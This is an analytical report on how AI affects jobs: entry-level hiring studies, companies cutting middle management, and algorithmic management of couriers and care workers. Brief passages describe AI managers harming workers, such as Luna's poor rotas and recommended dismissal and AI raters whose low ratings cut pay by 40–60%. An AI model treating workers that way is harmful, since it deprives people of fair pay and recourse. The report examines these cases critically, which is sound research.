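AI can also make representatives more productive. A study that Punongbayan cites found that AI assistance let support staff resolve 15% more issues an hour. A company handling the same number of issues would need about 13% fewer people, and it would keep them all only if lower costs brought in 15% more work. Punongbayan therefore treats the Philippine total cautiously, since hiring might have been even stronger without automation. The association has also cut its 2028 employment target from 2.5 million to at most 2.14 million, although the old target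 would have required the industry to grow by almost 10% a year.

Call centre companies expect large savings. According to Revelio Labs, TP aims to save €150–170 million a year through AI and other cost cuts, and the chief executive of its competitor TaskUs has said AI agents could cut customer support costs by 25–50%.

People who leave call centres in the middle-income countries don't usually move up. Of those who change jobs, only 10.8% reach technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay is 7–13% higher. Half go into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money. Few seem to become supervisors of the AI agents that answer customers.

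### Shrinking without layoffs

Call centres can shrink quickly without dismissing anyone, because staff turnover is high. Roughly half of all customer service representatives quit within a year, according to a McKinsey estimate in Value the Markets' *AI shakes up the call center industry*. A centre with 100 representatives therefore has to hire about 50 people a year to stay the same size. If it hires only 40 and AI does the work of the other ten, that is still displacement, even though nobody was laid off.

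The loss falls on people who would have got those jobs. They are hard to identify because they don't appear in layoff statistics, and many will never know that AI was involved. Most would have been young, since these are often first jobs. In BuzzArena's *L'IA a déjà supprimé 75 000 emplois en France*, Antonin Bergeaud, an economist at the French business school HEC, makes the same argument about offices in general, saying that a firm that gives beginners' tasks to AI can recruit less and leave some vacancies unfilled.

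Firms also hire less when interest rates rise or customers spend less, so researchers who find a fall in hiring still have to show that AI caused it.

### Young workers in three countries

Studies usually rate each occupation's exposure to AI by how many of its tasks an AI system could do or help with, then compare employment in the more and less exposed occupations. An occupation can be rated as highly exposed even if employers have not adopted AI. The table compares the results for young people over periods that start in late 2022 and end between March and August 2026.

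| Country and age | What the study measured | More exposed jobs | Less exposed jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 22–25 | Number employed | Down 11% | Up 10% |
| France, 21–29 | New hires on permanent contracts | Down 28.3% | Down 7.5% |
| Canada, 15–29 | Hiring rate | From 3.2% to 3.0% | From 4.0% to 3.3% |

The French fall looks larger than the American one partly because it is a fall in new hires. A firm that hires 28% fewer people this year still employs most of those it hired before.

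#### The United States

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. Its headline figure is that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed ones. For every 100 young workers in each group in November 2022, there were about 89 in the exposed occupations by June 2026 and 110 in the others. The 19% is the gap between 89 and 110 as a share of 110, not the share of young workers who lost their jobs.

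Experienced workers had no comparable gap. In the same exposed occupations, employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10%. Young workers also left or lost their jobs less often than before, and this decline was at least as large in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed, so the gap among young workers comes from weaker hiring. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports the same pattern in customer service, where employment of older representatives held steady or grew while employment of the youngest fell.

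Critics have proposed several other causes. Google economists blamed interest rates, according to Fortune (2026). *Is it AI or is it remote work that’s spiking youth unemployment?* (Dobson, 2026) describes research suggesting that working from home makes employers less keen to hire young people, who need more guidance. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested both explanations. In their main comparison, employment of young people in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates left this difference almost unchanged, and adjusting for remote work reduced it to 15 points.

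Education made a much bigger difference. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halved the gap to 9 points. With all three adjustments it was 8 points, too small to distinguish reliably from zero. Graduates may be having a hard time for reasons unrelated to AI. But AI is also good at the kind of work graduates do, so the adjustment may remove part of the effect the researchers were looking for. They found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, which makes it harder to attribute everything to a glut of graduates.

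A further check used data on how people use Anthropic's model Claude. Youth employment fell in jobs where people mostly used Claude to do tasks for them, but showed no such pattern in jobs where they mostly used it to help with their own work. We would expect this difference if AI were replacing junior staff, and it's hard to see why interest rates would cause it.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have measured AI's causal effect. Employment trends in exposed and less exposed occupations already differed somewhat before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. The gap is also smaller in national surveys than in the ADP records, which overrepresent large firms. Total employment in the ADP sample grew by about 6%, and even the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%. AI has probably reduced entry-level hiring in the US, but the 19% figure is not a reliable estimate of the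 reduction.

#### France

*Generative AI*, an October 2026 study for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found a similar pattern in hiring. The gap between more and less exposed occupations was 20.8 percentage points for people in their twenties and 3.8 points for those over 50, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés*. Permanent hires of young developers and software engineers fell by 42%. Hiring of young people in the exposed occupations also fell by 22.1% across all contract types, so firms had not just switched to temporary contracts.

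Alliancy's *Les recrutements des jeunes décrochent dans les métiers exposés* also reports a second comparison, between firms that use AI intensively and other firms. Nearly 600 of some 6,000 firms said they were intensive users. Their hiring of young people had fared worse than at the other firms, but their total employment showed no statistically significant fall relative to the others. The researchers asked about AI use only in early 2026, long after the hiring gap had opened, so the intensive users may be firms that were already hiring fewer juniors for another reason.

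Some French headlines went further than the study. Clubic's *Alerte sur l'emploi des jeunes* announced that AI had destroyed 75,000 permanent jobs a year. That is the entire fall in young people's permanent hires in the exposed occupations. If hiring there had fallen by only 7.5%, as it did in the least exposed occupations, the loss would have been about 20,000. The remaining 55,000 or so is due to AI and everything else that affected the two groups of occupations differently.

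Young people in exposed occupations were also keeping their jobs longer. Among them, the number of permanent contracts that ended fell by 23%, compared with 6% in the least exposed occupations. When fewer people leave, firms have fewer vacancies to fill, so they would hire less even without AI. In the US, the number of young people employed in exposed occupations fell, which longer stays alone could not have caused. The French figures on hiring and departures do less to rule out this explanation.

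#### Canada

Statistics Canada's autumn 2026 study, which used labour force surveys going back to 2006, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring or increased job separations. HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* reports that the youth hiring rate fell by about a sixth in jobs with little exposure to AI, but by only about a sixteenth in jobs where AI might substitute for people. If AI were the main cause, the rate should have fallen more in the second group. The comparison is imperfect because the age group starts at 15 and the less exposed jobs probably include many teenagers in shops and cafés.

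Hiring in jobs that involve a lot of coding fell from 2.5% to 1.9%. However, Tahsin Mehdi, a co-author of the study, points out that the rate had risen above 5% around 2020 and 2021, so firms may have hired too many people during the pandemic. Mehdi adds that US tariffs and changes in immigration also make the effect of AI hard to isolate in Canada.

The Bank of Canada's findings are somewhat gloomier. Since 2019, unemployed people have had more trouble finding jobs in highly exposed occupations, relative to less exposed ones. The rates at which workers lose or leave their jobs have stayed about equal between the two groups, which again points to a problem of hiring rather than layoffs. But 2019 was three years before ChatGPT, so AI can't have caused all of the change.

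Given these results, AI is likely displacing some junior staff in the US and perhaps in France, while most employment in exposed occupations has held up. This pattern could change quickly. In a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 firms, Genre and Parpais found that firms expected AI to moderately reduce employment within three years.

### Who will train the next supervisors?

Call centres usually promote supervisors from among their representatives. Someone who has handled a thousand refunds knows which excuses are genuine and which part of the policy makes customers angry, and that also helps in checking an AI agent. As in software, beginners have nowhere to start if an agent handles all the simple work. Canadian HR Reporter's *How AI is closing the door on entry-level workers* (2026) cites experts who warn of a "crisis" if the supply of future leaders dries up. Bergeaud expects a shortage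 partly because young people who see no openings will train for something else.

So far this is mostly a prediction. Alliancy reports that the Banque de France study cites theoretical work on such a loss of skills, but that no French result confirms it yet. The American data don't show firms running short of experienced people either. It is too early for a shortage to appear, since a person who failed to get a first job at 22 when ChatGPT appeared is only about 26 now.

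A modest fall in hiring might still leave enough people to promote to supervisor. Suppose the kitchenware chain has 100 representatives and has to replace two of their supervisors each year. If it used to hire 50 beginners a year, it could hire 40 and still have plenty of candidates. It may also need fewer supervisors once it has fewer staff. Forrester expects new jobs monitoring and updating AI agents, but fewer than the number that disappear. A shortage of supervisors is more likely if the chain stops hiring beginners, or if only the hardest cases are left and nobody has time to teach beginners how to handle them.

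AI might also help beginners learn faster. In the study that found a 15% gain in productivity, the least experienced staff benefited most. They kept some of their improvement when the AI system was temporarily unavailable, so they had apparently learned something and not just copied its suggestions. But these beginners had jobs dealing with customers, and the software assisted them. The study can't show how people would learn in a call centre where an AI agent deals with the customers instead.

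Leggett suggests small teams of a couple of representatives, a manager and an AI specialist, so that a newcomer can learn from difficult cases alongside experienced colleagues. The Straits Times article similarly calls for paid apprenticeships. Either would cost more than the old system, in which beginners covered their own cost by answering easy questions. An employer also bears the whole cost of training someone who may soon leave for a competitor. Half the staff in this industry quit within a year, so many employers will probably prefer to wait for others to do the training.

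## Companies that cut layers of management

Some large companies have been removing levels of management between the chief executive and the lowest-level managers, such as team leaders in a call centre. The business press calls this trend the "Great Flattening" and often attributes it to AI. If AI has taken over the departing managers' work, this is displacement. But companies also cut managers to save money or speed up decisions, and they did so long before AI agents existed.

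### What a middle manager does

A middle manager supervises other people and reports to a more senior manager. The category manager for camping gear at the kitchenware chain has about six duties.

| Duty | Example |
|---|---|
| Relaying information | Tells the board why tents are selling slowly, and tells the buyers what the board decided |
| Coordinating | Makes sure the stoves reach the shops before the summer advertising starts |
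| Assigning work | Chooses which buyer will look for a new supplier |
| Judging | Decides whether to drop a cheap supplier with a poor safety record |
| Coaching | Teaches a new buyer to read a contract |
| Answering for results | Explains to the board why the camping line lost money |

AI systems are best at relaying information, the part of a manager's job that Kai-Fu Lee expects to fade. Deloitte's *The work chart vs. org chart* illustrates what is possible with a hypothetical company's monthly accounts. In the old process, an accountant reconciles the figures, an analyst explains them, and a manager spends about two days editing the result into a presentation. In the new one, software reconciles the figures, one person drafts the explanation with AI, and the manager reviews it in less than half a day. Nobody loses a job in the example. The manager saves about a day and a half a month,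 or 7% of their time, so a company would need the same saving from about 14 managers before it could do without one.

AI also coordinates and assigns some work, although Luna's rotas at Andon Market show how badly this can go. Employers still seem to want people for these tasks. *Skill Deprioritization*, a study of the organising skills that firms ask for, found that generative AI led firms to give some of these skills less priority, but demand for task allocation and conflict resolution held steadier.

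Fairly ordinary software can also reduce the need for managers. *Collaborative Work Management Technologies and Managerial Intensity in U.S. Corporations* found that firms that adopted shared tools for organising work later hired fewer managers per non-manager and let staff make more decisions themselves. This is probably because staff needed less supervision, rather than because each manager became better at supervising.

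People still do most of the judging, coaching and taking responsibility for results. Deloitte expects these duties to become harder, because the cases that still reach managers will be ambiguous.

### Citigroup: 13 layers to eight

The US bank Citigroup cut its management layers from 13 to eight, as Zillman (2026) reports in *As part of her Citi turnaround, Jane Fraser cut management layers*. The change is often cited as an example of flattening, but AI had little or nothing to do with it.

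Citi (2023) announced a reorganisation in September 2023 under which the heads of its five businesses would report directly to the chief executive, Jane Fraser. The bank abolished two layers of management between them and her, along with regional layers in Asia, in Latin America, and in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Citi said it wanted faster decisions, more accountability and a stronger focus on clients, and did not mention AI. Fraser told investors that the changes were ultimately about accountability and had eliminated 35 committees, according to BusinessLIVE's *Citigroup CEO Jane Fraser announces management shake-up* (2023).

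Citi (2024) declared the main changes complete in March 2024. ChatGPT had appeared only 16 months earlier, and no AI agent at the time could have run part of a bank.

The job cuts went on for longer. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Citi had shed more than 10,000 jobs and was approaching a planned total of about 20,000, and linked the cuts to the same restructuring. AI may since have helped the bank manage with fewer people, but it can't explain the decision to remove the layers. The magazine Success nevertheless lists Citi in an article on how AI is "dissolving the middle layer", an explanation that came later and from outside the bank.

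In April 2026, the bank reported its highest quarterly revenue in a decade, and its shares have risen by about 80% since Fraser took over. But Fraser also sold many businesses and tightened internal controls, so it is impossible to tell from these results how much the flatter structure contributed.

### Coinbase: no more pure managers

Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, gave two reasons for cutting about 14% of its staff in May 2026. Markets Media's *Coinbase Reduces Staff by 14%* (2026) reproduces his email to employees. He wrote that the crypto market was down and Coinbase had to reduce its costs, and that he had watched engineers use AI to finish in days what once took a team weeks.

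Coinbase would have at most five layers below its two top executives, and some leaders would have 15 or more people reporting to them. It would no longer have "pure managers", since every leader would also have to do the same work as their team. Fortune (2026) adds that Coinbase might set up one-person teams, in which an employee directs AI agents and does the jobs of an engineer, a designer and a product manager.

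Armstrong named AI as one of two causes. Companies sometimes cite AI to hide other reasons, but Armstrong put the downturn first, which makes the email more believable. If Coinbase grows during the next crypto boom without rebuilding its layers, AI (or at least the new structure) probably mattered more than the market did.

Armstrong's examples are about engineers, non-technical staff who now write software, and automated workflows. None of them shows AI doing a manager's job. AI could still displace managers indirectly by doing their subordinates' work, because a project that takes two people instead of eight needs much less coordination.

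The new rules change the role of the managers who stay. Coinbase wants them to do a lot of their own work and also lead big teams, which looks difficult. Harter's *Span of Control* reports research by the polling company Gallup in which 97% of US managers already did some work of their own besides managing, typically for 40% of their time. Those who spent more time than that mostly had small teams, and nearly half managed fewer than five people. They were less engaged in their jobs than other managers, and the problem grew with the size of the team.

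### Block: AI as the coordinator

Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, wants AI to replace the hierarchy itself. Dorsey's essay on the subject came out weeks after Block cut its staff by 40% (Munis, 2026). The essay's co-author, Roelof Botha of the investment firm Sequoia, sits on Block's board.

Dorsey and Botha, in *From Hierarchy to Intelligence*, put the number of people one leader can manage at between three and eight. The Roman army worked within this limit by nesting its units. Eight soldiers shared a tent under one leader, ten tents made a century, and larger units built up to a legion of about 5,000. Each level passed information up and orders down, and modern companies inherited this structure through the Prussian army and the American railways. Spotify, Zappos and Valve all tried flatter structures and ran into problems. Dorsey and Botha think such experiments fail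 in large organisations because only a hierarchy could carry the information, and they argue that AI can now carry it instead.

In place of these managers, Block plans to use what it calls a company world model, a picture of the business that AI keeps up to date. It would show what people are building, what is stuck and where resources are going. Block's staff work remotely, so most of their decisions and discussions already leave a written record for the AI to read. A second model would describe customers based on their payments. If it showed that a restaurant was about to run short of cash, the system could put together a loan and offer it before the owner asked, without any product manager having designed that offer. The plan would therefore give AI some of the strategist's decisions as well as the middle manager's.

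People would have one of three roles. Specialists would build and run the systems. "Directly responsible individuals" would each take charge of a problem, such as the loss of a certain kind of merchant, perhaps for 90 days. Lee uses the same title for the managers who remain. Player-coaches would do hands-on work and develop the people around them. Dorsey and Botha conclude that Block needs no permanent layer of middle management.

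But people in the new roles would still do much of the old manager's job. AI would do the relaying and most of the coordinating. The directly responsible individuals would set priorities and answer for results, the player-coaches would coach, and people would still make the ethical, unfamiliar and high-stakes decisions. Dorsey and Botha don't estimate how many people this would take compared with the old structure, so the essay doesn't show how many managers AI would displace.

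AI was a stated reason for the upheaval at Block. Sequoia's *Jack Dorsey*, the introduction to a podcast with Dorsey and Botha, presents the staff cut and the rebuilding around AI as one project. Yet after the cut, both men still said the change was in its "early stages" and expected parts of it to break. Much of the work that AI was supposed to take over can't have been automated when the people left, so Block seems to have cut staff in anticipation of what AI would do.

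Even so, the idea spread quickly. About a month later, Armstrong described Coinbase in his email as an "intelligence" with humans around the edge, wording very close to Dorsey and Botha's.

### How many people each manager has

If companies in general are removing managers, those who remain should have more people to supervise. Two American sources suggest that the number of people per manager, called the span of supervision, has grown.

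Terrazas (2025), in *The Manager Mass Exodus*, used the records of 8,500 firms with two to 500 employees that were customers of the payroll company Gusto from January 2019 to September 2024. In 2019, these firms had three to three and a half non-managers for each manager, and by late 2024 they had nearly six. In a firm of 100 people, that is a drop from roughly 23 managers to 15.

Only part of this drop came from losing managers. Terrazas also writes that the firms cut 14% of managerial roles. If that figure covers the same period, their total staff must have grown by about 30%, and hiring other people lowered the managers' share more than cutting managers did. Some of the managers also left voluntarily. In Axios' *Middle managers fade as AI rises* (2025), a Gusto economist says that small companies often didn't replace a manager who had left, and gave the team to another manager.

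Despite that headline, Gusto's data are weak evidence about AI, because they end in September 2024, before most small firms could have used an AI agent for anything important. Terrazas points to cost control, since the ratio began to climb faster in early 2023, when inflation and interest rates were high. The differences between industries also fit this explanation better. Transport, warehousing, education and health care had some of the largest increases, while information and professional services, where AI is most useful, added less than one employee per manager in five years.

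Using more recent Gallup data, Harter reports that the average US manager had 10.9 people in 2024 and 12.1 in 2025, nearly 50% more than in 2013. But the median stayed at five or six. A few very large teams account for the difference. If nine managers have six people each and a tenth has 55, the average is 10.9. If the tenth team grows to 67, the average rises to 12.1, even though the other nine teams stay the same size.

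The Gusto and Gallup figures can't be combined, because Gusto covers only small firms and divides the number of non-managers by the number of managers, whereas Gallup measures the size of managers' teams across the workforce. Both are consistent with a real drop in the number of managers per employee, but Gallup's median suggests that most managers have not yet been affected.

Research on larger firms provides better evidence of a link with AI. In *Corporate Hierarchy*, Ewens and Giroud (2025) reconstructed the hierarchies of more than 3,100 US public companies from the online CVs of seven million employees. The companies had ten layers on average and tended to become flatter after they adopted AI. *Firm Investments in Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Changes in Workforce Composition* found that investment in AI was associated with a larger share of junior staff and smaller shares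 of middle managers and senior staff. Neither result proves that AI did the managers' work, because a company that is modernising may well buy AI and remove layers as parts of the same plan.

### Gartner's forecast

In October 2024 the consultancy Gartner (2024) predicted that, through 2026, 20% of organisations would use AI to flatten their structure, "eliminating more than half of current middle management positions". Much of the talk about AI and middle management goes back to this prediction.

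The forecast most naturally means that 20% of organisations would each lose more than half of their middle managers, and Cybersecurity Dive reported it that way at the time. Success later left out the 20% and wrote that AI-driven restructuring could eliminate more than half of middle-management positions by 2026. If organisations are of similar size and each of the 20% removes half of its middle managers, the total number of middle managers falls by 10%, not 50%.

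The forecast period is almost over, and even Gartner's original forecast looks much too high. In the most recent survey by the consultancy Korn Ferry (2026), 42% of organisations had cut management roles in the past year, by any amount and for any reason. For Gartner's forecast of a fifth of all organisations to be right, nearly half of those would have to have used AI to remove most of their middle managers. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the Great Flattening was still "far from mainstream" and that the biggest changes were concentrated in technology-minded companies. Neither source measures exactly what Gartner predicted, so they can't settle the matter, but they make the forecast very hard to believe.

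Gartner has also become more cautious. Its original forecast warned that the remaining managers might feel overwhelmed and that junior staff might miss out on mentoring. That warning is the main message of its later *How Agentic AI Is Reshaping Manager Oversight*. A manager of eight people who each use several agents has far more to oversee than a manager of eight people without agents. Gartner now says companies that widen spans without allowing for this will probably have to rehire middle managers. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from an economic model, in which firms that flatten too early run short of experts to check the work and handle exceptions.

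### Hourglass or flat firm?

Mihnea Moldoveanu, the Toronto scholar who expects AI to displace supervisors first, argued in December 2026 that firms are taking on an hourglass shape, with few middle managers, and losing what those managers used to supply. The forecasters of 1958 expected the same shape, but Moldoveanu treats it as a loss.

Several duties in the table above support the worry. The board can learn from an AI summary that tents are selling slowly, but the category manager also remembers that the last cheap supplier's tents leaked, and teaches the next buyer to check. Terrazas warns that firms lose this kind of knowledge along with the managers. Deloitte recommends flatter structures, but expects that firms that remove layers without finding another way to train juniors will be short of capable people within a few years.

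The case for flatter firms is also reasonable. Decisions pass through fewer people, leaders are closer to customers, and it is easier to see who is responsible for a failure. The bank analyst Mike Mayo told Zillman that after Citi's reorganisation "there's nowhere to hide". Ewens and Giroud found that companies with more layers of management had higher administrative costs and that flatter ones coped better with COVID-19.

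But taller companies also had better operating performance in the same study. Terrazas found that industries with more managers produce more per hour, but this is weak evidence, because a utility's output per hour depends heavily on its power stations. Clifford Oswick, a professor of organisation theory at Bayes Business School, calls the research on flat and tall firms mixed and considers structure one of the least important things about an organisation. André Spicer, the school's dean, says that big teams without a hierarchy often split up and create a makeshift one. If so, when a company cuts middle managers, employees without the title or pay take over some of their work.

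Moldoveanu's concern about what firms lose seems better founded than the hourglass model. An hourglass has a wide base, but firms in the US and France have been hiring fewer young people for the jobs most exposed to AI. Where that continues, the firm gets narrower at the bottom as well as in the middle.

### After the cut

Korn Ferry (2025) surveyed more than 15,000 employees. In the US, 44% reported cuts in levels of management, 40% felt a lack of direction at work, and 72% of senior executives felt stretched beyond their capabilities, compared with 47% of executives elsewhere. Worldwide, 41% reported such cuts and 37% said the lack of managers left them without direction, according to Hunt Scanlon's *Power Shift*. In Korn Ferry's 2026 survey of more than 16,000 people, 42% reported cuts, 39% said the lack of managers left them without direction, and 55% of the remaining managers said they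 were exhausted.

Surveys like these are much better at showing how large numbers of people feel about work than why they feel that way. Korn Ferry did not compare the same teams before and after a cut, and tired managers are common in companies that cut nobody. A company in trouble is also more likely both to dismiss managers and to lack direction. It isn't clear whether the 39% refers to all employees or only to those whose employers had cut managers. If it refers to all employees, many of those who feel directionless must work at companies that made no cuts, because otherwise more than nine in ten people at the companies that did would feel directionless. The 42% of "organisations" presumably reflects what employees reported, so a company with many respondents could be counted many times.

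The surveys can't show how much AI contributed to the cuts either. Korn Ferry's 2025 report describes middle managers as an early target when companies need to save on labour, which is an older and simpler motive. The share of respondents reporting cuts also barely changed between the two surveys, while AI agents improved a great deal. Korn Ferry, Deloitte and Gartner all sell advice on organising companies, which they can offer both to firms that want to cut managers and to firms that regret cutting them. Their figures may still be right, but this commercial interest is a reason to prefer payroll and CV data where they exist.

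Gallup sells training and assessments for managers, so the same caution applies to its most practical finding. About seven in ten employees who strongly agreed that they had received meaningful feedback in the past week were engaged in their work, whatever the size of their team. Only one in four of the other employees were engaged. But engaged employees may be more inclined to call a conversation meaningful. Harter says that 15 to 30 minutes a week per person is enough. That adds up to between an hour and a half and three hours a week for a team of six, and up to seven and a half hours for the 15 people that a Coinbase manager may now have.

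AI can shorten the status meetings around those conversations, but it can't let a manager's team grow without limit while the conversations themselves need a person. *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (Farach, 2026) makes the same point about decisions: if each employee still brings the manager a few decisions that only a person can make, the time those decisions take limits how many people the manager can supervise.

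## Software that assigns, monitors and disciplines workers

If conversations with staff limit how many people a manager can supervise, a company can raise that limit by having fewer conversations. Ride-hailing, delivery and warehouse companies did this years before AI agents existed, through algorithmic management, which is the use of software to assign, monitor, rate or discipline human workers. The software can be quite simple, and some of it uses no AI, but many of its decisions are autonomous. Platforms were suspending workers this way long before Luna recommended dismissing an employee who had been late.

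### One shift on a delivery app

Suppose a courier delivers one of the kitchenware chain's online orders through an app. Witzak (2026), in *A window of opportunity at risk*, describes how platforms' algorithms allocate tasks, set prices, evaluate performance and impose sanctions. These are most of the decisions a supervisor at a traditional courier firm would make.

How much a person can change the software's decisions depends on the platform. *How Perceived Lack of Benevolence Harms Trust of Artificial Intelligence Management* (Li and Bitterly, 2024) surveyed 400 delivery riders in mainland China. Half worked only for an algorithm, which assigned orders, punished delays with fines or suspensions, and decided whom to dismiss. The other half used the same app but also had human managers, who held daily check-ins, changed unfair assignments and helped riders challenge penalties.

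| Step | What the software decides | Where a person can step in |
|---|---|---|
| Offer | Which courier gets the order | A manager, if there is one, can change an unfair assignment |
| Price | What the delivery pays | The courier can dispute the pay, often only with a chatbot |
| Tracking | Whether the courier is on time | The courier can report a delay, again often to a chatbot |
| Rating | How well the courier has worked | A manager can discuss problems at the daily check-in |
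| Penalty | Whether to fine the courier or suspend the account | A manager can help the courier contest it |
| Dismissal | Whether to close the account for good | Nobody, unless the platform or the law provides for it |

In most rows, the software acts first and a person gets involved only if somebody complains. Suppose the courier reaches the shop on time, but the saucepan isn't ready and the delivery arrives 20 minutes late. The app records the late delivery but may not record the reason. A human manager could phone the shop and cancel the fine.

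Without such a manager, the courier has to explain the delay to the app. Fairwork (2025), a research project that rates working conditions on platforms, reports that a chatbot replaces most forms of human management for US ride-hailing and delivery workers. Workers use it to contest their pay, cancel shifts, report closed restaurants and ask for help in emergencies. In Information Age's *AI bosses causing headaches for gig workers*, Alexi Edwards, a gig worker and Transport Workers Union delegate in Australia, complains of a "hostile AI gatekeeper" between workers and human support officers. A union delegate probably hears about the worst cases, but Fairwork describes much the same arrangement.

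The price the software offers for a job can also be misleading. Platform workers spend a substantial share of their time searching and waiting for jobs without pay, according to research that Witzak cites. A courier who waits unpaid for 20 minutes of every hour earns a third less per hour than the rate for time spent delivering.

Similar software has spread to health care. Fairwork describes apps that approve a care worker for a shift, notify the medical facility, clock the worker in and out, and send their pay. Others track the location of home carers for the elderly and warn carers who are too far away to reach their next client on time.

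Fairwork concludes that AI is "eating the managers". Many platforms had few managers to replace, because they started with the app and never hired any. This makes displacement hard to measure. If a platform without dispatchers takes customers from a taxi firm that has them, the taxi firm's dispatchers lose their jobs, but the platform's records show no cuts.

The two groups of Chinese riders used the same app, so the software's abilities can't explain why only one group had human managers. The companies could choose whether to employ managers, and some evidently thought they were still worth paying for.

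### How common it is

Ordinary employers use such software too, usually in a milder form. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* reports on a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. In the US, 90% of managers said their firm had at least one tool for instructing, monitoring or evaluating workers. The share averaged 79% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and was 40% in Japan.

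These figures are high partly because the definition is broad. The survey asked about 15 uses, from allocating work schedules to keeping a leaderboard of staff, and a firm counted if it had just one. The definition includes software that collects data about workers without processing the data, so a digital time sheet could qualify. But more than three quarters of the American managers reported ten or more of the 15 uses, so the US figure would still be high under a narrower definition.

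Firms are more reluctant to use software to evaluate workers than to instruct them. In the four European countries, 69% had tools that give instructions, but only 35% had tools that evaluate performance. Across all six countries, 23% used software to reward good performance and 14% used it to sanction poor performance. Automatic fines for lateness, which are routine on some delivery platforms, are therefore still fairly unusual elsewhere.

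European surveys of workers and of firms give very different estimates of how common algorithmic management is. De Micheli, Dente and colleagues (2025), in *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace*, a study for the European Parliament, report that it affected 42.3% of EU workers in 2024, ranging from 27% in Greece to 70% in Denmark. A survey of enterprises found it in only 14.5% of firms. Some of the gap arises because the surveys asked different questions, but large companies also adopt the software more often. If a town has nine firms with ten employees each and one firm with 500, and only the largest uses the software, then 10% of the firms use it but 85% of the workers are affected.

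De Micheli and colleagues estimate that the share of affected workers could rise to 55.5% in the medium term. In their statistical model, this increase is associated with slightly more stress and a measurable loss of autonomy and rest. They also find that most current tools assist human managers rather than fully automate decisions, but often still make the work more intense.

### What managers say about their own work

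In the OECD survey, 60% of the managers who used the tools said their decisions had improved. They had more information, decided faster and felt freer to make decisions themselves. The OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace*, the longer study of the same survey, adds that managers often feel more satisfied with their own jobs.

The managers also said that the skills they need had changed. Sixty percent reported a greater need for analytical skills, such as interpreting data, and 3% a smaller one. For social skills, such as listening and resolving conflicts, 32% reported a greater need. This looks like a shift in the manager's role from drawing up the rota to dealing with workers' complaints about it.

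The survey can't show whether there are fewer managers, though, because it covered only people who still had the job. They could be satisfied even if the total number of managers was shrinking.

Nearly two thirds of users had at least one concern about the tools. The most common, at 28%, was unclear accountability for wrong decisions, and 27% had trouble following the software's logic. A manager who approves a rota every week without understanding how the software produced it makes the decision only formally, like the buyer who approves draft orders without reading them.

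Workers are less enthusiastic about the tools. TUAC's *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections*, a trade union response to the survey, cites other evidence of higher stress, heavier workloads and lower trust among workers. TUAC reports that 63% of firms say they consult workers about the tools, but that they mainly consult managers.

### An AI manager against a human one

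The Canadian company Student Marketing Agency employs university students to do marketing for small businesses. The students work remotely and choose their own hours. The agency took part in a trial of an AI manager from the US company Inspira. The software helped employees plan their work, sent reminders, checked their timekeeping and recorded how long they spent on each client.

Inspira ran the trial with academics from Columbia University, Arizona State University and the University of Wisconsin. According to the BBC's *Would having an AI boss be better than your current human one?*, 26 of the agency's 83 employees took part, along with their senior manager, Hannu Rauma. One group had a human manager as a coach, another had the AI manager, and the third had both.

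| Coach | Planned the workday in advance | Logged in on time |
|---|---|---|
| AI manager | 44% | 42% |
| Human manager | 45% | 44% |
| Both | 72% | 46% |

The trial is only weak evidence that AI and human managers work best together, because it split 26 people into three groups. With about nine members in each, two or three unusually organised students could raise a group's score considerably. The third group also had two coaches instead of one, so it may have planned more because it got more reminders. In that case, a second human would have worked as well. The extra planning hardly affected whether people turned up on time.

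A worse problem is that the trial's figures appear to differ between accounts. Grensing-Pophal's *Is There Management Potential for AI?* describes what is almost certainly the same trial, with 27 participants from a digital marketing firm, but reports that the AI manager got people to plan their day 74.32% of the time and the human manager 60.41%. The discrepancy may come from an earlier stage of the trial or another way of counting. But if the AI manager alone scored 74%, the human in the third group added nothing, contrary to the usual interpretation. Because this is a vendor's trial with two sets of results, it is a poor basis for deciding how many managers to employ.

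Rauma had felt bogged down by everything going wrong in the teams. Once the AI manager took over the reminders, Rauma could concentrate on the company's growth and got on better with the staff, a relationship that had previously felt "like a father-child situation". This is one satisfied customer's account, but it fits what managers told the OECD.

### Lower trust and lower pay

Workers trust an AI boss much less than a human one, even when both make the same decisions, according to HKUST Business Review's *AI Managers May Be Efficient—But Do Workers Trust Them?* (2025), which summarises Li and Bitterly's research. The survey of Chinese riders could not establish this alone, because riders with human managers also got practical help and may have differed in other ways. Li and Bitterly therefore asked 400 US employees to imagine delivering food for a platform, and varied only the description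 of the boss, keeping pay and monitoring the same. These participants only imagined having the boss, but the two studies have different weaknesses and their results agree.

Workers may distrust AI managers in general but still accept their pay decisions. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025), an AI manager monitored workers, rated them in real time and based their pay on the ratings. Its ratings were lower than those human managers gave, and lower than workers expected from their own assessments. Workers earned 40% less than under human managers but stayed just as motivated. The researchers think that motivation depended on whether workers felt fairly treated, and that workers did not hold the low ratings against the AI manager. The pattern does not hold for every system, and a second AI manager cut wages by 60%.

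A short experiment can't show how a courier would react after a year of low pay, but it weakens the idea that workers will complain whenever the software treats them badly. A platform that checks only disputed decisions would miss every case in which the courier wrongly assumed the algorithm was right.

### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive, proposed in late 2021 and agreed in 2024, gives platform workers new rights over automated decisions. It covers businesses that organise paid work requested by customers, operate at least partly online, and use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions. More than 28 million people work through such platforms, according to EU figures cited by Witzak.

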